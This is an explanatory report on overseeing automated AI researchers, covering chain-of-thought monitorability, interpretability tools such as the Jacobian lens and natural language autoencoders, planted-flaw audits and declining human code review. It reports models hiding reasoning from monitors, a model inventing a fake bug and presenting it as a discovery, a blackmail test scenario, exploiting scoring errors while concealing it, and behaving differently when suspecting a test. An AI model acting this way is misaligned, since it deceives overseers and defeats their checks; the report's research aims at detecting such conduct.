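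Reinforcement learning did little damage to monitorability, which rose at first and then stayed roughly level over two of OpenAI's large training runs. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might turn out differently.

A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which can make it harder to monitor. OpenAI trained a series of models across a hundredfold range of initial training compute and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But the small model needs more computing power to produce its answers, and may end up slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the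 exact size of the tax is uncertain.

A company could accept a somewhat slower or weaker automated researcher in order to judge it by its reasoning, but this would put the company at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't make the same tradeoff.

### Why OpenAI now relies on it less

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* was still reassuring. Six months later the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can sometimes alter or omit their written reasoning, and Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra is considerably better at this than Sol.

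The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" and lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths". Longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but the comparison at equal lengths suggests that a difference in length doesn't fully explain the decrease.

OpenAI based its warning largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors, and it thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need less reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on reading the reasoning, though, a less monitorable model would get fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

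Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the forty researchers who signed the 2025 paper. Monitoring the chain of thought had been the company's main bet for checking whether its training methods worked, and Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes how far OpenAI went to protect it. The company tried not to supervise the reasoning during training. When it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly so that nobody would later press the company to make the text presentable. But OpenAI's ability to rely on the method, he writes, is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons, and each weakens a different part of the original case:

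- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free of that pressure.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it. This makes their propensity to think out loud less dependable.
- With better initial training, models have become much smarter without writing any reasoning at all. More tasks therefore fall outside the group for which writing is necessary.

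The last of these will be hard to reverse, because it comes from the same improvement that makes the models useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) supports Pachocki on this. It measured what models can do without a chain of thought, and how far they can control what they write in one. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. According to the paper, models will probably become harder to monitor as companies scale them up.

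This is compatible with the 2025 finding that reinforcement learning did little harm, because the earlier study measured how well monitors performed, while the November study measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, adds that in some of the tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. So the November study is good evidence about the direction of the trend, but weaker evidence about how much companies' ability to monitor their models has declined.

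Pachocki still hopes that research can improve monitorability, and there is some early support for this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

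H stands for uncertainty, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains after someone has read the reasoning. The training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried this training on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. It is unknown whether the training would work on something like Astra. A text can also make the output easy to predict without explaining it, for example if the agent wrote only "I'll favour numbered steps".

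### Whether it still beats watching the actions

An overseer can ignore the reasoning and read only what the agent did, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed, but in 2025 this clearly worked less well. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a monitor that read the reasoning could be far more effective at catching models that gamed their scoring than one that saw only actions and outputs. It worked even when the monitor was a weaker model than the one it watched. In OpenAI's larger set of evaluations, the reasoning was substantially more useful than actions and outputs in almost every setting. Monitors also gained more from extra thinking time when they could see the reasoning, which matters if weaker systems are going to supervise stronger ones.

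A 2026 test had the opposite result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations in the records of GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the log of actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning.

The monitor may also have cleared more innocent records when it could see the reasoning, which would have partly offset those misses in its overall score. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records compared or explain why the monitor got worse, and the exercise was a simulation. The institute worries that models from the same family have similar blind spots. At OpenAI's request, it had temporarily used only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and it says this restriction made its evaluations less effective.

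One possible explanation is that the reasoning offered a plausible excuse for actions that the monitor would otherwise have flagged. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. If so, the problem is partly in how monitors use the reasoning. An overseer could run the monitor once on the actions alone and once on the full record, and investigate if either run raised an alarm. In the British test, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations but raised more false alarms.

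Test results may also be a poor guide to ordinary work, because models often suspect that they are being tested. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI looked for that suspicion in the reasoning of six models. It appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. The reasoning revealed suspicions that a log of actions would not have shown, though the figures count only those that the models wrote down.

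Reading the reasoning as well as the actions still seems worthwhile, because the favourable evidence covers many more settings than the British test does. But most of that evidence comes from models older than Astra, and it doesn't justify ignoring a suspicious action just because the reasoning looks innocent.

### What the reasoning could show about the filter

The overseer in the filter case wanted to know why the agent gave higher scores to pages with numbered steps. Suppose the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the standard tests are full of problems that need step-by-step solutions, so text with numbered steps should raise test scores. The overseer would have found it hard to learn this from the code. The two-point gain may reflect a match between the filter and the tests, and users who mostly want help with letters may not benefit.

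The reasoning could also show how the agent dealt with its failures. An experiment log might list 300 filters, but the chain of thought might show whether the agent knew the best result could be luck and left this out of its report, or never considered the possibility. The overseer should distrust the two points either way, but a deliberate omission would also be a reason to distrust the agent's other reports.

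None of this establishes whether the filter is good, because even perfectly faithful reasoning would give the overseer only the agent's opinion of the filter, including any mistakes. Suppose the agent writes that short sentences are usually a sign of poor text, and that removing such text will help the model. This may be why it built the filter as it did, but the agent may still be wrong. If it never checked how the filter affects minority dialects, the overseer won't find any loss there by reading its reasoning. The overseer also can't learn from it how a large model will actually behave when nobody has trained that model yet.

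The hardest case is a chain of thought that never mentions the tests, although the filter suits them suspiciously well. The agent may have had other reasons for favouring numbered steps. But its training may also have left it favouring whatever raises test scores, and it could do this without writing anything down. The overseer could ask it follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind its replies. If that revealed nothing, any remaining evidence about why it chose numbered steps would have to come from its behaviour in other cases or from the activity inside its network.

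## Reading the computation inside a model

A company that runs its own automated researcher can record every number the network computes, including those behind a choice the agent never explained in writing. For every token, each layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret because they have no labels. Much of interpretability consists of working out what they mean.

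### From numbers to an explanation

Investigators begin by recording activations as the model processes a text. They usually take them from the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. In the first layer, this list holds little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer it holds the prediction of the next token. Most of what the model computes in between also passes through this list.

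The next step is to find directions that stand for concepts. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and models often seem to represent a concept as a direction in that space. The further an activation lies in the direction for "exam", the more strongly the model is representing exams. The easiest way to find such a direction is a linear probe. An investigator collects activations from texts that are about exams and from texts that aren't, and a computer finds the direction that best separates the two groups. But the investigator has to choose the concept in advance, and a probe can also detect information that the network contains but doesn't use.

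A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, or features, and rewrites each activation x as a combination of a few of them. Let dᵢ be the direction of feature i, with a fixed length of 1, and let fᵢ be how strongly that feature is active (zero or more). Apart from a constant, the rewritten activation is x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ, and in the standard version training makes this sum as small as possible:

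‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and its copy. It makes the features account for what is in the activation. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. Without it, the autoencoder could copy the activation almost perfectly by using thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. The penalty keeps the number of active features small, so a person has some chance of recognising what each one stands for.

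The number λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for that readability. Suppose an activation contains a concept at strength 2, and no other feature overlaps with it. Recording the concept at strength f leaves an error of (2 − f)² and adds a penalty of λf. The sum is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 1, the autoencoder records a strength of 1.5 instead of 2. If λ is 4 or more, it leaves the concept out. Neither term depends on whether the concept affected the model's decision.

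*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features get their labels only afterward, when someone inspects what activates them. For a given input, investigators can then draw an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a graph to explain an odd answer from Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem, so the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. That feature later outweighed the "ends in 92" feature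 from the tool's output.

A graph like this relies on approximations, and its labels may be wrong. As a last step, investigators therefore intervene by changing the supposed cause inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They can strengthen a direction, remove it, or swap it for another.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

The largest recent set of interventions comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which depends on this average:

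J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ,t would alter h_final,t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, so J_ℓ captures a general tendency rather than a quirk of one text. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's final step gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

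Researchers gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, random swaps within the same category produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested, and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

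The model seems to have used the animal to get to the number. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. If the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In another experiment, on 90 such questions, Gurnee and colleagues used an ordinary probe to find the representation of the hidden step, then split it in two. The part made of lens directions typically accounted for only 10–15% of its variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the rest worked 28% of the time, and only 6% once they stopped it from feeding back into the lens directions. Any method that aims for a small reconstruction error could therefore reproduce nearly all of an activation and still miss what decided the answer.

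Many tasks don't depend on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue a passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Even at the heaviest setting, this hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests or at judging whether a text was positive, but accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, which fits the idea that the text serves as working memory.

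### What "global workspace" means here

The name comes from a theory of the human brain, in which many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the lens directions play a similar role in a language model. The model can report what the directions represent, call it up on instruction, reason with it and pass it to many operations. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match.

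They don't claim that the model is built like a brain. A transformer has no obviously separate specialised modules and no loops like the brain's. They also take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), written with colleagues, they call the finding a landmark but list several ways the model differs from people, including that it has no body and no lasting memories of events. They also asked about capacity, because about 25 lens directions can be active at once, while people can hold three or four things in mind. But many of those directions are aspects of the same idea, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about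 six of the words at a time.

In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports a partial replication on a model with public weights. This matters because outsiders can't inspect Claude's internals.

The most useful claim for an overseer is that much of a model's flexible reasoning passes through a small set of representations that people can read as words. Most of the comparison with the brain doesn't matter for oversight. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the point where the model switched plans, and "fake" before the model had written anything that suggested deception. An automated researcher under pressure to produce a result could do something very similar.

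In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a fictional company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" as it read the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. The model had avoided blackmail partly because it recognised the test, which people could not have learned from a log of its actions.

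They also used the idea to change a model's behaviour. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give an honest, principled answer if someone interrupted its work to ask for its reflections, then tested it without interrupting. On reports about work in which an agent had invented a bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions that the training had strengthened raised the score to 0.22. This supports the link between what a model is ready to say and how it reasons. It also means that training a model to talk well about its motives can change what the lens shows, so a developer has to check, as they did, that the behaviour has changed too.

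The lens has large gaps. It covers only concepts that a single token can name, it lists words without showing how they relate, and no one can make sense of some of its lists. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might become automatic with enough practice and bypass the lens directions. If training has made raising test scores a habit for the agent that built the filter, the lens might show nothing about tests when the agent chose numbered steps.

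### Describing activations in sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in whole sentences, whereas the lens gives single words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second attempts to reconstruct the activation from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close. The reconstruction error is the same kind as in a sparse autoencoder, but the requirement to use text replaces the sparsity penalty.

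They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the error divided by the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect score is 1. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At least a fifth of the variance was therefore missing at the one layer each system describes. The missing part could be important, because a small part of a representation can decide an answer.

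This training doesn't reward the first copy for writing true descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly hurt the reconstructions, which suggests that the reconstructions depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words rather than on a private code between the two copies. Still, many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For example, descriptions of a text about Korean history mentioned a source that the text never names. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes or recur over several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could only establish this for claims about the text, because they can't check claims about what the model was "thinking".

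Researchers can partly check these descriptions by intervening on the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the network's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

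The method has already helped researchers find the cause of a real problem. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as probably a Russian speaker, long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

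They also used the descriptions to look for signs that models suspected they were being tested, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the models had not written down any such suspicion. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. But on the blackmail test, the method found less suspicion than the model had written down, apparently because the sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

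Some newer work gives reasons for doubt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a very similar system by Chalnev. The system's descriptions were good enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify an activation without showing what the activation represents.

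### Finding a flaw that someone planted

Investigators rarely know the true explanation of a model's behaviour, which makes their tools hard to test. One solution is to train a flaw into a model and see whether someone else can find it. In a well-known example, Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study lists 52 errors in the automated scoring that developers use in training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit most of these supposed errors and to hide that it was doing so.

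Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent tools and asked it to find the root cause of the quirks in a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting scoring errors. Finding a single quirk, such as adding chocolate to recipes, didn't count. With natural language descriptions, agents could succeed without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual quirks, but not for the idea that connected them.

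When agents could search only the first stage of the training data, they often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing. The result also depended on choosing the right layer, which the researchers knew from earlier work. Descriptions from deeper layers mentioned specific quirks but not the scoring errors behind them.

Gurnee and colleagues tried their lens on a model with the same planted objective. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never showed them in a comparison model without the flaw. But the researchers knew which two words to count, whereas an overseer who doesn't know whether there is a flaw would have to notice them among many ordinary words.

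Their other planted flaw was a habit of cheating on coding tasks. At the start of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and similar words. But many of these words also appeared in an earlier version of the model, which had read about such cheating but had not yet learned to do it through reinforcement learning. The lens may partly have been picking up what the model had read rather than what it was going to do.

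Results also vary with the kind of flaw. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training. The method recovered the secret word from most models that had learned to conceal one. It did less well than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in many other contexts.

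### Whole models or particular questions

Some researchers hope to describe a whole model in detail, including all its important features and the connections between them. Only a nearly complete description could show that a model has no harmful aim, because a partial one could always have missed it. Current methods are far from providing this, since they leave much of even a single layer unexplained. Finding the smallest circuit behind a behaviour is also probably intractable in the worst case.

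Others would settle for tools that answer particular questions, such as whether a model suspects a test. The two Anthropic studies mostly support this modest aim. Gurnee and colleagues call their lens a useful addition to an auditor's tools but do not claim that it would catch every sophisticated plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend forming hypotheses from the descriptions and then checking them by other means. This can work well when there is odd behaviour to start from, as with the Russian answers, but it works less well for an agent whose output looks fine.

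Critics doubt that either programme will keep up with the models. The methods are still changing, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced another variant of the sparse autoencoder in June. New models may also need new tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* found that a natural language autoencoder still works on lightly retrained versions of its original model, but reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model tested, and overseers most need to understand the largest models.

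Human attention is probably a tighter limit than computing power. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix per layer, so a company can apply it to enormous numbers of activations. But someone still has to decide which of the resulting words matter, and agents that work around the clock produce far more of them than people can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already used one model to grade the descriptions another wrote. The critics are right that human attention won't grow with the models, but this is a better argument against reading everything than against investigating a few important decisions closely.

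### What a successful explanation leaves open

The choice of a filter for a company's next large model is important enough to investigate. Suppose the investigators succeed completely. They find that concepts about exams and scores were active when the agent decided to favour numbered steps, and that the agent proposes a different filter when they remove those concepts. The overseer then knows that the agent was aiming for high test scores, even though the agent never wrote this down.

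That is a good reason to distrust the two-point gain, but the filter may still be good, since text that explains things in steps could also help users. Even if the active concepts had been clarity and usefulness, we still wouldn't know whether the filter is good, because activations, like written reasoning, can show only what the agent took into account. To judge the filter, someone still has to examine the documents it discards and test a model trained on the rest.

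## How people review work that is produced faster than they can read

Suppose an engineer needs a week to review the filter and the experiments behind it. In that week, the agent could propose several more filters, and the company may be running thousands of other agents. Even if the engineer could understand any piece of the agents' work given enough time, they might never read most of it.

### How much there would be to read

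Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much text an automated research organisation might produce. He assumes 10,000 agents that each write about 1,000 tokens a second, or ten million tokens a second in total. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 5 tokens a second, so keeping up would take two million people reading at once. Because the agents also work nights and weekends, the organisation would need more than eight million readers if each worked 40 of the week's 168 hours.

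In Lermen's comparison, the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 researchers could read if reading took up their whole working week. The world's computing capacity for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of agents grew as fast, after four years they would write about a million times as much as the same researchers could read.

These inputs are rough guesses. Agents often wait for experiments to finish, and a company might not have enough computing power to keep 10,000 of them busy. Lermen's scenario also goes well beyond present use. His agents would run for 42 hours for every hour his researchers work, compared with about three at OpenAI in August. But even three hours of output would be too much to read in an hour, because an agent that writes 1,000 tokens a second writes 200 times as fast as a person reads.

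Reviewing also takes longer than reading at 250 words a minute. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outsiders checked a single safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They found substantial problems, including an important premise that Google DeepMind had supported with little more than an analogy.

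A better objection to Lermen's estimate is that nobody needs to read everything. Managers don't read every email their staff write, and most of what agents write concerns dead ends and routine steps. But someone has to find the parts that matter, which in the filter case might be one line in the log showing that the winning filter was the best of 300.

### Why summaries don't remove the problem

An AI system could summarise the work for reviewers. For Lermen's 1,000 researchers to keep up, the summaries would have to be about 10,000 times shorter than the original text, so a 20,000-page record would become two pages. A summary that short leaves out nearly everything, and reviewers have to rely on the system that wrote it to include what matters.

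An overseer can quickly check a summary for false claims by comparing a few of its sentences with the passages they describe. But she can't find an omission this way, because the summary has no sentence about the missing passage. She would have to read parts of the full record without knowing where to look. If the crucial passage is on one page out of 20,000 and she reads 200 pages at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it.

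She therefore has to judge the summariser instead of the work. A company can use other AI systems to check the summaries, but Lermen points out that people don't yet know how to build a reliable AI overseer, which is one of the goals of safety research. He also expects people to stop checking once the first few summaries prove accurate. Researchers have documented this kind of complacency in other automated work, and he thinks it will be worse here because research is hard to spot-check.

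### What has happened to code review

Programmers have reviewed each other's work for decades, and their reviews leave records that researchers can count. A programmer usually submits a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve before the change becomes part of the program.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of finished changes within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

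| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the growth in unreviewed changes because the total also grew. For every 100 changes before, there were 310 afterwards. The number that got no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, much less than the total. Most of the extra reviews people did were approvals without comment.

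The company measured its success by the number of finished changes per engineer, which roughly doubled. This measure did not show that people were reviewing less of the code.

It's less clear whether the code got worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the reviews people stopped doing had not been catching much. But people undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and some faults take a long time to appear. For example, people might not undo a bad data filter until a large model trained on the filtered text had disappointed its users. He and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other problems, such as code that is harder to maintain. They studied only one company,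 which was unusually keen on AI.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared the first three months of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. People reviewed close to 80% of ordinary changes throughout, but they commented less on the changes they reviewed. In early 2024 they left about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the others.

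Part of the fall in comments per line comes from changes getting longer. The detailed figures from Bodkin and colleagues imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, or about 770 if it had traces of AI. Comments on each reviewed change fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. The line counts also include program-generated files that nobody would normally read. Still, reviewers made somewhat fewer comments on each change even though the changes were much longer.

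The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is weak because many AI tools leave no trace. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use in only 17% of changes by the end of the study period, so the other changes must include a good deal of AI-written code. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, typically by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared when projects were weighted by their number of regular contributors. The clearest drop in review was for 42 accounts that each submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and about a fifth in June 2026. The drop was smaller among projects that were active throughout, and Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, not by whether they used AI.

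Both studies count comments, but a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to say. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, which neither study measured directly. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no real power to prevent. A reviewer who approves hundreds of long changes without comment may be in that position.

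Public code may also be a poor guide to what happens inside the leading AI companies, where the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers "are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He added that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. A few remarks can't show how common this is, but these come from people at companies where agents do a large part of the research.

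### Losing the skill to review

Using agents may also make people worse at reviewing, so hiring more reviewers or slowing the agents down may not be enough. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation. When a machine does most of the work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what it is doing. They then have to take over in the rare cases it can't handle, which are often the ones that demand the most skill.

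*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper also describes how the damage could feed back into the agents. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results, and a tired overseer tends to approve a plan that is confident and easy to skim. If developers treat that approval as a sign of success, training will make agents more likely to write such plans, and the next overseer will have even less reason to stop and think. The paper presents this as a risk and does not show that it has happened.

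In the best-known experiments on AI use and skill, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned some professional software engineers to work with AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that those engineers later scored 17% lower on a quiz than the others (about 0.74 standard deviations) and did not finish significantly faster. Screen recordings suggested that people who stayed engaged with the problem learned more than those who handed it to the AI. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who stayed engaged may have been better learners anyway.

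Other trials described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI assistance made people do worse once they had to work without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a supervised trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were largest for people who had used the assistant to explain ideas. These results suggest that the effect depends heavily on how people use AI.

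Another experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), tested whether students remember code they have just handed in. It compared 29 students who programmed with AI and 26 who programmed without it. Two days later, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of their own code, compared with 4% of the other group. The group without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one task, which may explain part of the difference.

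These results fit Bainbridge's argument, but they test only part of it. The engineers and students were mostly learning something new, while Bainbridge was also concerned about experts losing skills they already have. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who report losing touch with the code they review, but these reports can't show how quickly an experienced researcher would lose the ability to judge a data filter.

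Some people expect the problem to fade as users adapt, just as they learned when to trust search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. A search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often as part of a long plan that is already under way. Mitchell and colleagues also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reason is stronger, because someone can get used to approving plans without getting any better at judging them, so practice might not help much.

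### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues collect a long list of remedies, many of them from older research on automation. An overseer could record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. Before opening the report on the filter, for example, she might write down how large a gain would justify adopting it, and on which tests. The agent's two-point gain would then be less likely to influence what she counts as large enough. She could also regularly build a filter without AI to maintain the skill she needs to judge one.

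A company can test its reviewers by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many they catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the company knows they miss some errors, which it couldn't learn from the number of approvals or comments. Their catch rate for real errors may differ from 60%, though, because the planted ones might be easier or harder to spot.

These remedies have drawbacks. Tracking how long reviewers take and what they miss is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results against the reviewers. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike tools designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. The remedies make careful review more likely, but they take time, so each person can review less work.

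### Requiring people to show that they understand

Another approach is to define how much people need to understand. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", a level of understanding below which people can still approve an agent's work but can no longer meaningfully oversee it. Lin and colleagues recommend periodically testing people's understanding without AI assistance, and having institutions act when it falls too low.

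Testing people without AI makes sense because two people can hand in equally good work with AI and have learned very different amounts from it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) examined the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. The patterns were consistent with tests that prohibit AI admitting people who use it to support their practice and excluding people who use it to replace practice. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as how often a first attempt succeeded, so the evidence is indirect.

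Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a threshold into a detailed procedure for AI companies, which they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a new dataset, a change to how the company trains its models, or an experiment and its conclusions. They study the code, results and records before they tell the team what they have chosen. They then call the people responsible, at short notice, to a meeting that might last 90 minutes and works much like an oral exam. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions.

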